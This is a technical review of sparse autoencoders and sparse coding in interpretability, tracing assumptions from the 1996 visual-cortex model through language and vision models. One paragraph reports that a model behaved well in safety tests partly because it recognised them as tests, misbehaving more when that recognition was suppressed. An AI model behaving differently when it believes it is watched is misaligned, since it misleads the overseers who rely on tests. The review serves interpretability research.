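|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

ReLU removes the weakest match only by also subtracting 0.2 from the others. TopK preserves the strongest matches but uses the same number of elements for simple and complicated inputs. JumpReLU lets the number vary. Its penalty counts active elements instead of adding up their sizes, an example of what Rehn and Sommer called hard sparseness. This penalty makes training harder because a slight change to a threshold usually changes no coefficient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use values near the threshold to estimate the effect of changing it.

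None of these designs restores explaining away. Even in TopK, the elements compete only through their rank, whether or not they overlap.

### The results of 2023

Two groups showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable elements in language models. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, analysed the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 elements, and they examined one with 4,096 in most detail. A rater judged how consistent and explainable samples of neurons and dictionary elements were, without knowing which was which. The median score out of 14 was 0 for neurons and 12 for dictionary elements.

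Bricken and colleagues also replaced the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. This worsened the model's predictions 21 per cent as much as setting all the activations to zero would have. The dictionary therefore captured most of what the layer contributed, though the model was very small.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters, and a larger model of the same family. They scored elements much as O'Neill and colleagues later did, with GPT-4 writing the explanations and GPT-3.5 making the predictions. Unlike in the later work, GPT-3.5 predicted the coefficient at every word, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients.

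In the group's first test, a dictionary with 2,048 elements, learned from 2,048 neurons in one layer, scored higher than the neurons, random directions, principal components and independent components. The dictionary had no more elements than the layer had neurons, so the improvement does not depend on an overcomplete code. Independent component analysis did no better than the neurons, although it learns nearly the same edges as sparse coding from natural images.

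A low score can reflect a poor explanation rather than an unclear element. One element was active on the signs for pounds, euros and dollars, but GPT-4's explanation mentioned only the dollar sign, and the element scored 0.38.

The researchers also compared the learned elements with single coordinates of the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. The learned elements did better both on passages that activated a coordinate strongly and on randomly chosen ones, but they had seemed no better when the test mixed the two. Some coordinates stayed high throughout any passage full of numbers, so an explanation such as "numeric values" could score well on the mixed test by distinguishing those passages from the random ones, without predicting anything about individual words.

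Besides explaining the dictionary elements, Cunningham and colleagues changed activations along them. Their test sentences required the model to work out which of two people received something. They could alter the model's answer with more targeted changes than earlier ways of dividing up the activations allowed. The BERT study lacked this kind of evidence connecting elements with the network's behaviour.

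### Larger models and simple baselines

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million elements on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some elements responded to the same subject in several languages and in images. About 2 per cent of elements were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million elements in use.

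Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million elements on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The dictionary therefore leaves out information that GPT-4 uses to predict text, even if its elements are easy to interpret.

Interpretability scores do not show whether a dictionary helps with anything that simpler methods cannot do. Tests of this in 2025 were mostly disappointing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers to detect properties of text in 113 datasets. Classifiers that used dictionary coefficients had no consistent advantage over ones that used the original activations, even when there were few training examples, the classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong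 or the test text was of a different type. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model's output towards a given subject. Asking for the subject in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple linear classifiers had beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The company continued to work on sparse autoencoders, and in December it published a new collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models.

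These comparisons use tasks in which the researcher already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples of it. A classifier can learn the direction for that property from the labels, while a dictionary learned without labels may have split the property among several elements or missed it. Dictionaries should be most useful when nobody knows in advance which property matters.

Anthropic used such dictionaries in its 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It looked for elements whose activity had increased during training and found some that were active when a test scenario seemed artificial. When researchers suppressed some of these internal representations, the model misbehaved more often in tests. Its good behaviour in the tests therefore depended partly on signs that they were tests, which is hard to learn from the model's answers alone. This is one case from the company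 that built the model, and it does not show how often a dictionary leads to such findings or whether another method would have found the same thing.

Sparse autoencoders remain in use in 2026, alongside related methods. Transcoders use a sparse code to predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers, as Yun and colleagues did for BERT. Barez and colleagues list failures including dead elements, duplicated elements, and general elements that stay inactive in cases that a more specific element has taken over. They also write that it is unclear whether current methods of studying a network's internal mechanisms are suitable and sufficient for the safety problems that behavioural tests handle badly.

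### Vision models

Sharma studied a dictionary learned from activations in the final stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a vision network that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. This stage divides a photograph into 49 regions and produces an activation vector for each. The dictionary accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variance in these vectors. Some of its elements were active mainly on recognisable parts of aircraft, such as the struts between a biplane's wings or the windows of a business jet.

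Sharma looked closely at eight elements, chosen by hand from the 100 most strongly active, so these examples do not show how interpretable the dictionary is as a whole. Even some of these eight responded to more than one thing. One was active on the rear landing gear and sometimes near the engines, but only on Boeing 737s. Because it is so close to the network's output, this element may represent the type of aircraft more than any part of it.

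Early layers allow a closer comparison with V1 and V2. Many first-layer neurons in InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers trained to classify photographs, are Gabor-like filters, as in AlexNet, and can be found without a dictionary. Somewhat later layers contain neurons that respond to curves, and Elhage and colleagues cite these as a clear case of neurons that match a property of the image. But researchers had found such neurons only for some orientations, although nothing about photographs suggests that the network should respond only to those.

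*The Missing Curve Detectors in InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found curve-detecting elements for some of the orientations missing among the known curve-detecting neurons. Because the missing orientations were already known, this is stronger evidence than a plausible name for an element. It supports the view that a network can represent a property along a direction that doesn't correspond to any single neuron. InceptionV1 learned the curve detectors while classifying photographs, and the autoencoders only located them afterwards, so the result does not show that sparseness caused them.

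## Which assumptions carried over

The 1996 model assumed, among other things, that an image is the sum of parts that occur independently of each other. The table compares the model's assumptions with those of the sparse deep belief net and of sparse autoencoders fit to activation vectors.

| | 1996 model | Sparse deep belief net (2007) | Modern sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Whitened patches of natural images | Patches of natural images | Activation vectors, usually centred |
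| How the parts combine | Weighted sum | Weighted sum gives each pixel's mean | Weighted sum plus a constant |
| Form of sparseness | Penalty on the coefficients of each input | Target for each unit's average activation | Penalty for each input, or a fixed count k |
| Relation between coefficients | Independent | Units with overlapping weights tend to occur together | Independent, also from one word to the next |
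| Dictionary elements per input dimension | 0.75 per pixel, about 1 per effective dimension | 2 in the first layer, 0.5 in the second | Often 8 or more |
| Values of a coefficient | Positive or negative | 0 or 1 | Zero or positive |
| How the coefficients are found | Iterative search | One pass | Usually one pass |

Researchers gave up the iterative search mainly for speed, but each of the other differences implies something about how a network represents information.

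### Linear sums

Sparse coding models its input as a sum of features. This assumption is easier to justify for a transformer, where each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, than for images, where objects hide one another.

It is less clear what kind of features are being added. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) breaks the usual hypothesis into three parts: each feature is a one-dimensional direction, the activation vector is a sum of these directions, and few features are active at once. A network's activation vector could still be a sum of a few active features if some of those features had more than one dimension.

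Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for violations of this kind in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature that lies along one direction can only be stronger or weaker, but they allowed a feature to be a point in several dimensions. They then defined when such a feature is a combination of simpler ones. They call it reducible if shifting and rotating its axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place might be independent, and breeds of dog might never occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

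"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder dictionary elements that point in similar directions, then reconstructing activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger language model.

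To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 29. The researchers then moved the point for one day to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of that activation vector to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. When they tried points across the circle's plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which a single direction isn't enough to specify.

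This is good evidence that these models compute with a two-dimensional feature. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model uses it for this task. Engels and colleagues also found few interpretable multi-dimensional features and do not know why. Such features may be rare, or they may have more than two dimensions and be harder to recognise.

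A sparseness penalty can obscure circular structure in the data. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1. A dictionary with four elements that point right, left, up and down can reconstruct any day from at most two elements, with coefficients that add up to 1.27 on average. A dictionary with one element for each day needs only a single coefficient of 1, so the penalty favours it. But the fact that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday then cannot be read from the coefficients. It is preserved only in the angles between the elements, so grouping them by direction could recover it.

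A curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold, and a larger dictionary can cover it with more and more elements. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this could do to a very large dictionary. They assumed that training places each element where it reduces the total cost most, that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the cost of a feature covered by n elements falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of elements, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

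N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times as large would find only about 20 times as many features. The problem can arise even if just one feature is a manifold. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, a dictionary of 100 million elements found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. They suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the elements of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries are active. But their formula sets the slope to −(1 + α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, imply a negative α, which their model doesn't cover. Estimates of β depend on the shape of the manifold. For the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. When the distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped falling after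 about two elements per dimension.

The distance may matter because an element with a fixed threshold responds to a wider arc of points farther from the centre. With a threshold of 0.97, it responds to points within 14 degrees of its direction at distance 1 from the centre, but within 61 degrees at distance 2. No threshold keeps the arc narrow at every distance. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, so the less harmful case may be the more realistic one. Michaud and colleagues say this is probably the strongest argument against the problem.

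For vision models, Chiaburu and colleagues tested the linear hypothesis indirectly. They trained three sparse autoencoder designs on activations from three vision networks, using three photograph collections. In every combination, the weighted sums accounted for 89 to 99 per cent of the variance. The elements were still hard to interpret. A language model's explanation of an element predicted its activity with an average correlation of at most 0.43.

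They also expected, from the linear hypothesis, that sparse codes would go with dictionaries whose elements are nearly at right angles, but they found the reverse. This is weak evidence against linearity because sparseness differed mainly between designs. The basic design used about 50 per cent of its elements for an input, TopK about 20 per cent and matching pursuit 0.8 per cent. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between three ways of training a dictionary. A code that uses half of its elements is also hardly sparse, and it is unsurprising that it reconstructs inputs accurately.

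### The form of sparseness

The systems in the opening table limit different quantities. Suppose that four dictionary elements encode four inputs in one of these ways:

| Code | Sum of all coefficients | Active coefficients in total | Most active for one input | Average for each element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: a different element for each input, at 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
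| Bunched: all four elements at 1 for one input, none for the others | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Constant: the same element for every input, at 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Faint: all four elements for every input, at 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

The absolute-value penalty is the same for all four codes. A penalty on the number of active coefficients, as in JumpReLU, is higher only for the faint code. A limit of one active element per input, as in TopK with k = 1, allows the separate and constant codes but not the bunched or faint ones. A target average of 0.25 for each unit, as in the deep belief net, penalises only the constant code. Reconstruction error also affects which code training produces, but when codes reconstruct the inputs equally well, the result depends on the form of sparseness.

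Using the same target average for every dictionary element would suit language models badly, because their features differ greatly in how often they occur. The slopes from Gemma Scope imply that the 100th most active element is on 14 to 30 times as often as the 10,000th. Element frequencies may not match those of the underlying features, but a spread this wide is hard to reconcile with a single target.

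Unlike the penalties used in sparse autoencoders, the deep belief net's target has the advantage of pushing silent units back into use. This difference helps explain why dead elements are common in sparse autoencoders.

A fixed count assumes that every input needs the same number of elements. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five artificial clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had similar total variance but spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder brought a cluster's error below 20 per cent of its variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A value of k that suits the 6-dimensional cluster therefore reconstructs the 62-dimensional one poorly. Autoencoders with ReLU or JumpReLU used more elements for clusters with more dimensions and kept the error below 20 per cent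 for nearly all of them.

### Independence between coefficients

The factorial prior of 1996 treats coefficients as independent, although the coefficients of natural images are not. Modern penalties that sum a separate term for each coefficient imply the same independence.

Language model activations also violate the assumption that dictionary elements are active independently of one another. Li and colleagues took a dictionary of about 16,000 elements for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and recorded which elements were active in each stretch of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) across 50,000 documents. They grouped the elements that tended to be active in the same stretches, then separately grouped those that pointed in similar directions. The two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance. For example, elements for mathematics and computer code formed their own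 group. Two elements can be active in the same stretch without being active on the same token, so this mainly shows that which elements are active depends on the topic of the text.

Hierarchies create a stronger dependence, because a specific property can imply a general one. For example, if a word is "short", it must start with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied two effects of such hierarchies on dictionaries.

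In feature splitting, a single element of a small dictionary becomes several more specific elements in a larger one. For example, an element for mathematics might split into elements for algebra and geometry. Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with separate elements for tokens that start with an uppercase L and tokens that start with a lowercase l. This kind of splitting need not cause trouble, since a researcher can find both elements and use them together.

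The other effect, feature absorption, is harder to notice. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, an element appeared to respond to tokens that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. An element for "short" was active instead. The "short" element had a component in the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main element's, but a coefficient about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation vector.

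The researchers confirmed this by changing the model's activations. Setting the coefficient of the "short" element to zero affected the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other element. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" element, zeroing that element no longer had a significant effect.

A small calculation shows why training produces absorption. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) the direction for whatever else identifies the word "short". Then the vector for "sun" is (1, 0), and the vector for "short" is (1, 1) because it has both properties.

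| Dictionary | Coefficients for "sun" | Coefficients for "short" | Sum for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the one with the merged element has a lower penalty. A one-pass encoder can produce its codes. For example, the filter (1, −1) gives the first element a coefficient of 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The merger works only because the specific property never appears by itself. If it did, as (0, 1), the merged dictionary would need a negative coefficient on the first element to reconstruct it, which sparse autoencoders do not allow.

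Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with four orthogonal features. An autoencoder recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with a more common one, its element took on the direction of the common feature, and the common feature's own element did not activate when both were present.

Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing a dictionary's size or sparseness was not enough to prevent it. First-letter elements in sparser dictionaries tended to be right when active but missed many cases, while those in denser dictionaries tended to catch more cases but were wrong more often. No element identified first letters as well as a simple classifier trained on the activations.

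Absorption matters most to someone who uses an element as a detector. An element for deception could be inactive because there is no deception, or because a more specific element is active instead. The absolute-value penalty would also favor absorption in models of image patches, but it would probably do less harm there, since nobody takes one inactive edge unit to mean that an image contains no such edge.

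### Dependence over time

The 1996 experiment treated image patches as separate samples. Sparse autoencoders treat activation vectors the same way, even though successive vectors come from the same text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, used the probabilistic reading of sparse coding to show what this assumes. The training cost adds up a penalty R for the code z at each position t, so the corresponding prior is a product:

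P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

Under this prior, the code for one word gives no information about the code for the next. The number of active elements also has the same distribution at the start of a text as hundreds of words later.

Activation vectors from two language models fit neither expectation. The number of dimensions in which the vectors varied rose steadily with position in the text, whereas it stayed almost constant in artificial data with the same statistics at every position. Lubana and colleagues also found that a weighted sum of 500 earlier vectors could account for up to 80 per cent of a vector's variance. Some of this is expected because 500 vectors can span up to 500 dimensions, but the activations were also significantly more structured over time than the artificial data.

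An autoencoder's codes can be correlated over time if the activations are, even though the penalty is based on an assumption of independence. The coefficients of natural images are likewise correlated under the 1996 model. The assumption only means that the penalty does not reward codes for changing smoothly or predictably.

Limiting a code to a few active elements can force it to represent some nearby points with different sets of elements. Lubana and colleagues prove that this must happen if the reconstruction is accurate and the activations near a point vary in at least as many dimensions as the code has active elements. On the weekday circle, for example, a code with one element for each day switches abruptly from the Monday element to the Tuesday element as a point moves gradually between the two days. Mistral has such intermediate points. In Engels and colleagues' tests, its vector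 for "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than its vector for "very early on Monday" did.

Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation vector into a part that earlier vectors predict and a new part at right angles to it, and requiring only the new part to be sparse. They report that the predictable part correctly represents the structure of garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong reading, and marks the boundaries between events in a story. Existing sparse autoencoders did poorly on these tests. The method still assumes that the new part is independent over time, but this is more plausible than assuming it of the whole vector.

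### Size, sign and scale

The best-known code of 1996 was roughly complete, whereas dictionaries for language models often have eight or more elements per dimension, and some have hundreds. Vision researchers had a reason to expect an overcomplete code because of the number of neurons in V1. Nobody can count a language model's features in the same way, so researchers choose the size of the dictionary.

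*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that if few features are active at a time, a single layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, and later layers can still read them easily. Large dictionaries are therefore reasonable in principle. However, this result does not show that any particular model stores that many features, and by the manifold argument, a dictionary with a million elements may describe far fewer than a million features.

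Comparing dictionary sizes also requires accounting for the sign of the coefficients. In the 1996 model, a negative coefficient inverts a basis function, so one function can represent both a light bar and a dark bar. A sparse autoencoder allows only zero or positive coefficients, so it needs two elements to represent both. For signals that vary in both directions, eight non-negative elements per dimension are therefore roughly equivalent to four signed ones. Hindupur and colleagues write the classical sparse coding problem with non-negative coefficients, but Olshausen and Field did not impose that constraint.

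A non-negative coefficient suits a property that is either absent or present to some degree, such as a mention of a monument, better than it suits a quantity with no special zero. Engels and colleagues cite studies that found directions in language models for longitude, latitude and year of birth. Subtracting the average gives such a quantity both positive and negative values. A sparse autoencoder then needs at least one element for north and another for south, and these can look like unrelated features.

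Olshausen and Field whitened their images, whereas interpretability researchers usually subtract a typical vector, such as the average or the median, from the activations and leave the differences in variance between directions. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. Missing 5 per cent of the variance along the first direction adds 5 to the squared error, while ignoring the second direction adds only 1. Training therefore mostly reduces error along high-variance directions, whether or not those directions matter.

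Some directions in a model's activations do not seem to matter much for meaning. In the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B, Li and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance mainly represented word length. This obscured relations shared by pairs of words, such as Austria and Vienna or Switzerland and Bern, because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other names. The relations became clearer when they removed such directions, using a method that requires knowing which word pairs share a relation.

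Whitening would reduce the influence of word length without that knowledge, but it would also amplify directions that contain mostly noise. Olshausen and Field could filter out the finest detail in their images because they knew it was unreliable. An activation direction with little variance could be noise or could strongly affect later layers, and variance alone is not enough to tell which.

### How the encoder limits what a dictionary can find

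The assumptions so far concern the cost function or the data, but Hindupur and colleagues showed that the encoder adds its own. In their description, an encoder first multiplies the input by its weights and adds biases, which gives each element a score. It then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list that its design allows. ReLU allows any list without negative numbers, and TopK also requires that at most k numbers be nonzero. JumpReLU combines two such replacement steps.

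These rules determine where in activation space an element is active. Hindupur and colleagues call this region the element's receptive field. For ReLU and JumpReLU, it is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so such an element can be active for all examples of a concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

If three clusters of activation vectors are centred at −3, 1 and 3 along a line, no ReLU or JumpReLU element can be active for the middle cluster alone. An element's score at 1 is always two thirds of its score at 3 plus one third of its score at −3. If the element is inactive at −3 and 3, both of those scores are zero or negative, so its score at 1 is too.

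TopK instead needs concepts to differ in direction. Without biases, tripling an input triples every score and leaves their order unchanged, so the clusters at 1 and 3 activate the same elements. The region in which a TopK element is active consists of one or more pyramids that spread out from the origin. Competition with other elements shapes this region, so it can be more flexible than a ReLU element's. Using a fixed k also means assuming that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

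Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters in two dimensions. Flat boundaries could separate the clusters far from the origin but not those close to it. They used the F1 score to measure how well each element's activity identified one cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU elements scored 1 for a distant cluster and at most 0.5 for a close one. TopK elements had middling scores for both, although the best one identified the distant cluster quite well.

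The researchers also designed an encoder, called SpaDE, that compares the input with a set of stored points instead of measuring how well it matches directions. Elements whose points are closest to the input become active, and their coefficients are positive and add up to 1. Its best elements had a perfect score of 1 for both clusters. On the vision network DINOv2's activations for photographs of ten kinds of object, SpaDE had the elements that best identified the classes. For four classes, including French horns and petrol pumps, its best element scored 1.

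ReLU appears weaker than it is when its elements are considered one at a time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, consider groups of ReLU elements that must all be active together. In the example with three clusters, an element active above 0 and another active below 2 are both active only for the middle cluster. They prove that a finite group can isolate a concept exactly when the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its examples, contains no other data. No group can therefore isolate a ring of points around another cluster, however large the dictionary is. Some hierarchies fail the condition too, because the examples of a specific concept can lie among those of the general concept it belongs to.

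SpaDE has assumptions of its own. Its elements work best for concepts that lie some distance apart, and it can split one concept into several if the code is too sparse. *Projecting Assumptions* presents SpaDE as an example of how to fit an encoder to the data, not as the best design for every purpose.

It also changes what a dictionary element represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. Directions let a reconstruction extend as far as the coefficients allow, and two properties present together add up, whereas a reconstruction from points is a weighted average of stored examples and has to lie between them. Points suit the clusters in Hindupur and colleagues' experiments, which involve only concepts that exclude each other. But the superposition hypothesis, which motivated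 applying sparse coding to activations, concerns features that can be present at the same time.

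## Whether the brain evidence makes sparse features the natural unit

Interpretability researchers often cite the V1 work to explain why they look for sparse features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a single account of representation for both brains and artificial networks. Combined with the V1 results, this account gives the following argument.

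1. A sparse dictionary learned only from natural images resembles the receptive fields of V1 neurons, which physiologists measured separately. At least one real neural system therefore seems to use the elements of a sparse code.
2. Artificial networks face a similar task. The world has far more properties than a network has neurons, but only a few of them are present in any one input.
3. Training makes a network's activation vector a weighted sum of directions, one for each property.
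4. If few properties are present at a time, the activation vectors determine these directions, and dictionary learning can find them.
5. People can understand the dictionary elements learned from networks, as one would expect if the elements stand for those properties.
6. Sparse features are therefore the natural unit for analysing a network.

The claim that activation vectors are sums needs support, because every layer of a network is nonlinear. Klindt and colleagues tested it by adding a vision network's activation vectors for two pictures, such as an elephant and a pink ball, and comparing the sum with the vector for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the sum was significantly closer to the combined picture's vector than the two separate vectors were to each other. Adding the pictures pixel by pixel gave no such advantage.

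Klindt and colleagues also cite a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about networks that classify objects. If the data come from a certain kind of random process and training reaches the best possible score, the activation vector is a linear function of the variables that generated the data. This is a reason to expect activations to be sums of features, independent of any analogy with the brain. But the theorem assumes equal numbers of variables and dimensions, so the network doesn't need superposition, whereas Step 4 is about more properties than dimensions. Klindt and colleagues list this mismatch among their limitations.

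Simply adding feature directions together loses information about which properties belong together. A blue triangle and a red square have the same four properties as a blue square and a red triangle, so the four directions add up to the same vector for both scenes. A network that can tell these scenes apart must represent something more than the four properties.

### What plays the part of the recordings

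In 1996, Olshausen and Field fitted their dictionary to photographs and compared it with recordings from animals. Accurate reconstruction of the photographs was not evidence about the brain. Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to the same activation vectors that they want to explain. Its reconstruction accuracy, like that of the 1996 dictionary, only measures fit to the data it was learned from, so researchers need separate evidence to test it, as the recordings provided for the 1996 dictionary.

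To closely replicate the 1996 test on a neural network, researchers would learn a dictionary from the network's inputs and then look for the same elements inside the network. The edge filters in AlexNet's first layer pass this test, but many methods other than sparse coding also learn edge filters. Researchers have used other checks for the middle layers of language models.

The most common test is human judgement. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues in which people had to pick the odd word out of a group whose other words were related by one coordinate of a word vector. They were right 57 per cent of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71 per cent with sparse ones. The sparse code was easier to interpret, but that does not make it correct. Klindt and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the true properties are more interpretable than any mixture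 of them. They acknowledge that such judgements depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

Testing many elements against a label also produces false discoveries. If a researcher tests 32,000 elements for a link with sentiment and none is linked, about 1,600 will still pass at the 5 per cent level. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this by giving each element an artificial counterpart with similar correlations but no link of its own to the label. An element counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its counterpart. Of the 512 most active elements in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, 129 passed, with a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries. The method guarantees that target only approximately here, because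 the counterparts come from a Gaussian model, which fits sparse coefficients poorly.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent of the elements represent noise or spurious correlations. This does not follow, since an element that represents dates could be real but irrelevant to whether a film review is positive.

Interventions are a more independent check because a standard autoencoder never uses the network's output in training. In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing an element removes the corresponding concept from the network's responses, whether activating the element alone produces it, and whether the effect is specific to that concept. But altering a direction that mixes two properties also changes behaviour, and a specificity test detects the mixing only if the researcher measures the relevant side effects.

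Researchers know the true features in artificial data, but they build the data as sparse sums. Success on such data, as in Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images, shows only that a method works when the sparsity hypothesis is true. The known gaps among InceptionV1's curve detectors provided a better test.

In some respects, these checks are stronger than those available for V1, because researchers can change one coefficient in a network, run the same input again and observe every consequence. This is far harder in a living cortex. The match with V1 is a good reason to try the method on networks, but it does not show that the method found the right units there. The case for sparse features in networks therefore has to rest mainly on experiments with networks.

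### From single neurons to directions

The V1 comparison matched each dictionary element with a single neuron. Applied literally to artificial networks, it suggests that the neuron is the natural unit, which the superposition hypothesis denies. A better analogy would need a part of the brain that mixes a sparse code into fewer cells than the code has elements.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) describes a theory of this kind. Only a small fraction of the neurons in one brain area send fibres to another area. If activity in the first area is sparse, the fibres carry a compressed mixture of it. Neurons in the second area could recover the original pattern by learning a sparse dictionary from the incoming signals. The signals on the fibres then correspond to a neural network's activation vector, and the neurons at each end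 carry the sparse coefficients.

This proposal about how brain areas might communicate fits transformers imperfectly. It implies that a network should have selective neurons wherever it has enough room for them. A transformer's feedforward layers usually have several times as many neurons as their input has dimensions, yet many of these neurons are polysemantic, as in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

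Many biological neurons also respond to several unrelated variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Klindt and colleagues treat this as the counterpart of polysemantic neurons in artificial networks. They note that codes spread over a whole population of neurons are common in motor control but seem to be less common in visual areas. V1 may therefore be an unusually favourable case for matching dictionary elements with neurons, and the evidence from it may not generalise even to the rest of the brain.

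### Sparse methods applied to brain recordings

If brain areas mix their signals, sparse methods should help to separate them. Hillar and Sommer describe a case with a good independent check, using electrode recordings from the hippocampus of rats moving around an enclosure. Individual neurons in the hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place. Neighbouring neurons fire in unrelated places, so the electrical field around many neurons seemed to contain little information about location. Dictionary learning split this signal into components that were each active in one place. Together, the components covered the whole environment and gave the rat's exact position.

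Dictionary learning does not need the rat's position, so the position can serve as an independent check on the learned features, as the V1 recordings did in 1996. The result shows that a sparse dictionary can recover a meaningful variable from a mixed signal. But much of the mixing happened at the electrodes, which picked up many neurons at once. The neurons were already selective, so this is not a case of superposition in the brain.

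Deconvolutional unrolled neural learning, or DUNL, deals with neurons that mix variables. Ba (2025) explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that it models a neuron's activity as a sum of brief response shapes that start at different moments and have different strengths. The code is sparse because few events occur at any one time. The layers of the network correspond to the steps of an optimisation, as in learned ISTA. Ba and colleagues used DUNL to split the responses of dopamine neurons into one component for the value of a stimulus and another for its salience, or how much it stands out. The method works on single neurons and single trials, without averaging.

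This supports the idea that a neuron's response can be a sum of meaningful parts. But the sparseness is mainly over time, and splitting a response into value and salience falls far short of finding thousands of unknown features in an overcomplete code. Ba notes that both DUNL and sparse autoencoders usually need a person to label the components, and asks whether those components are the true ones.

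Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, applied a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer that decodes brain activity and was trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. From V1 recordings, POYO+ predicted the direction of a moving grating and the rate at which its stripes passed, each with about 45 per cent accuracy. The autoencoder was trained on the transformer's 64-dimensional activation vectors and had 192 elements, 20 of which could be active at a time. Passing the activations through the autoencoder lowered both accuracies by about 5 percentage points.

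The elements were more selective than the original coordinates. The median element still responded to 16 of the 40 combinations of grating direction and rate, compared with 36 for the median coordinate. Removing the elements associated with one property made the transformer worse at predicting that property, so these elements contributed to its computation.

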